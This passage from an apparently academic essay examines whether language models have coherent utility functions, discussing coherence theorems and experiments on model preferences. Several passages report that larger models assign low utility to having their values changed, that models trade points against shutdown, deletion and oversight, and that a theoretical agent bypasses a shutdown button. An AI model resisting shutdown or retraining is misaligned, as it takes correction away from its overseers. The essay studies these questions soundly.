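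More capability therefore gives good grounds to expect better world models and more planning, but much weaker grounds to expect one stable objective. The maze network switched between goals depending on distance, and a sentence in the prompt can change a language model's goal. A model could plan very competently towards whatever goal the current task supplies without having a utility function that lasts from one task to the next. The argument that shutdown would interrupt the task still applies to such a model while it works. Proofs about protecting a utility function from change apply only if the goal persists through training, and the reasoning in GLM-5.3 is an early sign that some models may act as though they had such a goal.

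## Utility functions measured in language models

A network that contains no utility function may still choose as if it had one. Many proofs about maximizers depend only on what the agent chooses, so they would apply to such a network. A theorem from economics specifies which patterns of choice count as maximizing a utility function, and researchers have begun to test language models for these patterns.

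### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries match the expected values of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
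- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same probabilities.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it likes some gamble between X and Z more than Y, and some other gamble between them less than Y.

The axioms also provide a way to measure utilities. We can assign a utility of 1 to a parcel that arrives on time and 0 to one that never arrives, then offer the delivery robot a choice between a late parcel for certain and a gamble that delivers on time with probability p and otherwise never delivers. If the robot is indifferent when p is 0.4, a late parcel has a utility of 0.4. The designer's original numbers, 10, 4 and 0, are the same function on a different scale. The robot doesn't have to store these numbers for the theorem to apply; it could use a lookup table, as long as its choices satisfied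 the axioms.

Now suppose the robot prefers on time to late, late to never, and never to on time, and will pay a cent to swap any outcome for one it prefers. It starts with a guarantee of on-time delivery. A trader swaps that for never, then late, then on time, charging a cent for each swap. The robot now has its original guarantee and three fewer cents, and the trader can start again. No utility function fits these preferences, because on time would need a higher utility than itself.

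Economists call this a money pump. Proponents of coherence arguments generalize from it. They argue that agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to losses of this kind, that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such losses, and that advanced agents will therefore act as expected utility maximizers. They often add that such agents will probably acquire resources and resist shutdown.

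### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that maximizing some utility function is too easy. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximizes U. A robot that only twitches is a maximizer in this sense, and so is a program that shuts down whenever asked. Even the robot that paid three cents maximizes a function that gives its highest value to going round in circles. We therefore can't infer that a maximizer will resist shutdown unless we also know what sort of thing its utility function ranks.

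Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah's conclusion, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still imply a pressure towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) instead restricts what the agent can value. In its deterministic setting, only the state at a fixed final time matters, so behaviour can fail the test. If an agent that can end in either P or Q chooses P from one starting point and Q from another, only a function that ties P and Q fits both choices. A function over whole histories could fit them without a tie.

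Another defense of the restriction is that training tends to correct circular preferences because they reduce reward. This argument probably matters most for current systems, but it depends on a claim about what training selects for, which no theorem about preferences establishes.

### Whether capable agents need complete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the first step of the argument, claiming that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes its axioms and doesn't involve losses. Arguments about sets of bets that guarantee a loss constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

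Completeness is the weak point. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, which is A minus a dollar, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent would keep B rather than trade it for A−.

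The policy doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and the agent foresees the trades. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

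In the discussion below Thornley's essay, Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions and offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. In the theorem, a function specifies how much an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If the agent never loses money on a round trip, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, since the function gives a number for every pair of worlds. The two largely agreed on the mathematics. Shah holds that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will pursue goals, and that plausible arguments of this kind exist.

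One could also reply that Thornley's policy fills in the missing preferences over time. An agent that has turned down A treats B as better than A− from then on, so after turning down many options it might be hard to distinguish from an agent with complete preferences. This depends on how long the agent keeps track of what it has refused, which could vary between systems. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular model's choices fit a utility function. They are informative only if researchers fix the list of outcomes beforehand, because otherwise Shah's construction can fit a utility function to any behavior.

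### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each language model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm picked the most informative ones to ask about. The study covered 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones.

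They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have means of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that a model will choose the second over the first 84% of the time, the third over the second 84% of the time, and the third over the first 98% of the time. Researchers can estimate the means from some pairs and check the predictions on others. Good predictions indicate that one scale fits all the choices.

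The fit improved steadily with model size. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Preferences were also more decisive in larger models, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness.

As models grew, their utility for a gamble, measured from their choices, came closer to the average utility of the possible results. This was true even when the question didn't state the probabilities, as with an election that several candidates might win. Simple probes could predict the utilities from the activations of larger models almost as well as the fitted scale did. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

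These results are hard to explain as noise, and they show that a language model's stated preferences are related to one another. Three features of the method limit what the results establish.

First, averaging over both orders removes order effects from the data. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes, and a flat utility function would fit it well. The largest models were decisive, so they weren't doing this, but the fit alone doesn't show how much their answers depended on position. Cullen and colleagues had to correct for the same bias in their experiments on shutdown.

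Second, the Thurstonian model assigns a utility to every outcome, so a missing preference can easily look like a tie. Researchers could tell the two apart by improving one outcome slightly and asking again, as in Thornley's ice cream example.

A model that ranks outcomes consistently may still plan inconsistently. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums after delays of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model scale. Proofs about MDPs use exponential discounting, under which the passage of time alone never reverses a choice. Hyperbolic discounting allows such reversals. For example, if each sum is divided by one plus the delay in months, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,500 next month (1,000 against 750). If both are delayed by another year, the $1,500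 is worth more (107 against 77), so an agent that discounted this way would plan to wait for the $1,500 but take the $1,000 once it became available.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which suggests an agent that would protect its utility function. The researchers note that this result doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values. They add that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, so its answer can depend on how the question is asked.

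### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

If a fitted utility function guides what a model does, the model should work harder for outcomes that the function ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the fitting procedure with four kinds of outcome: policies, and lives saved among different religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. This replicates the earlier finding that the choices are consistent.

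The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the model had ranked that outcome in its top third, and in the other in its bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing what was at stake. The researchers used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt:

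| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do excellent work or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first row comes from 8,400 pairs of entries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome.

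The other rows rule out several explanations. An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best, and the judges could detect the improvement. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced work no better than a prompt with nothing at stake, so the models weren't giving full effort to saving lives whatever the nationality, which would have explained why rank made no difference. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the work, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

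A maximizer that didn't believe the text about the sponsor would also ignore the prize, and the experiment can't fully rule out this explanation. The result for harmful outcomes is evidence against it, because the text did change the quality of the work in that case. That effect looks like a trained aversion to helping with harm, which the models could have without ranking outcomes in general. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, and they allow that preferences might motivate behaviour in other settings. They report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

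### Trading points against shutdown and oversight

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, test whether language models will give up points to avoid or gain outcomes that might matter to an AI system. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, with the goal of scoring as many as possible. In five versions of the question, choosing 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at a severity from 0 (none) to 10. In a sixth, choosing 2 earns the model free time. The researchers asked each of eight models every question 50 times at each severity.

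A model that weighs points against the penalty should take the 3 points while the penalty is mild and give them up once it becomes severe. The table shows the severity at which five of the models switched, according to a curve fitted to their choices:

| Model | Deletion | Shutdown | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 12.32 (off the scale) | No significant effect |
| GPT-4o | 3.89 | −5.56 (off the scale) | 7.34 |
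| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.50 | No trade-off | No trade-off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.50 | 2.99 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.49 | 8.45 |

Mikaelson and colleagues found that severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 pairings of a model with a penalty or reward. They classed only five as coherent and found no trade-off in 26. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

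The count of five is probably too low. To qualify, a model's rate of choosing its usual option had to move in one direction across all eleven severities. With only 50 answers at each severity, chance will often produce a small reversal. GPT-4o's response to deletion ranged from always choosing its usual option to never choosing it, but it counted as weak because the change wasn't smooth enough.

The 26 cases without a trade-off aren't evidence of incoherence either. A model that always takes the 3 points is consistent and is doing what the prompt asked, and a utility function that counts only points describes its choices exactly. GPT-4o's answers about shutdown are stronger evidence against a stable utility function. According to the fitted curve, it gives up the points about 90% of the time at severity 0, when no shutdown would follow. The mention of shutdown seems to have affected its choice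 more than the consequence did.

### Sensitivity to wording

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows how much a prompt's design can affect a model's answers. It repeats an earlier experiment on trolley problems, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?", always offered the answers in the same order, and referred to the scenarios by name. When the new study removed these features, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time, and all four OpenAI models agreed. A poorly designed prompt can therefore hide a stable pattern as well as create a false one. The study also cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed results by up to 76 percentage points.

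Models can also rank items consistently but be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, the person should need $7 to accept the pen in place of the mug. An answer of $4 would still rank the mug above the pen, but no single set of values would fit all three numbers. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarize the models' answers. These judgements were about what somebody else wants, so they don't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*. But many of the proofs depend on amounts. Armstrong's compensation term, for example, is a difference between two expected utilities, which can't be calculated from a ranking alone.

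### Using a fitted function as a premise

A fitted utility function justifies predictions about how a model will answer more questions of the same kind. That is useful if people give the model similar choices in practice, such as ranking proposals for aid. The function can't yet serve as a premise in a proof that assumes a utility maximizer, because such a proof applies the function to everything the agent does. For the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, a function that predicted 94% of choices was almost no use for predicting effort.

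The premise fails for small differences in utility, even within the question format. Soares and colleagues' compensated agent writes software that ignores the shutdown button because 10 is more than 9.99. In the Thurstonian example above, if two outcomes had means 0.01 apart and a combined variance of 1, the model would choose the better one only 50.4% of the time. The fitted model describes an agent that usually chooses the better outcome when the difference in utility is large, but chooses almost at random when it is small. A proof would have to hold despite this near-randomness, as Nayebi's bound does for a policy that is slightly worse than optimal.

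To support a stronger claim, a fitted utility function would have to predict when a model will give up resources in settings unlike the one used to fit it. Researchers could fit the function with paired questions, then give the model a long task in which it can spend part of its budget on an outcome that nobody asked for. If the function implies that the outcome is worth three units of budget, the model should be willing to spend two units on it but not four. These choices should hold under different wordings, and the function should predict them better than the assumption that the model follows instructions. The gridworld and language-model experiments on reward and shutdown suggest why this comparison matters, since models often acted on the goal that the task or prompt supplied.

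Another test would be to change the function. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. If the fitted function governs behaviour, the model's actions in long tasks should also change, by an amount that researchers can calculate beforehand. This test would be the nearest equivalent in a trained network to changing the delivery robot's 0 to −8.

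It takes less evidence to justify a warning than a guarantee. A proof that an agent will accept shutdown is of little use if the agent departs from its utility function in one case out of a hundred, but a tendency to resist could be dangerous even if it appeared that rarely. Larger models assign low utility to having their preferences reversed, which is therefore a good reason to test whether they resist retraining, though it isn't evidence that they do.
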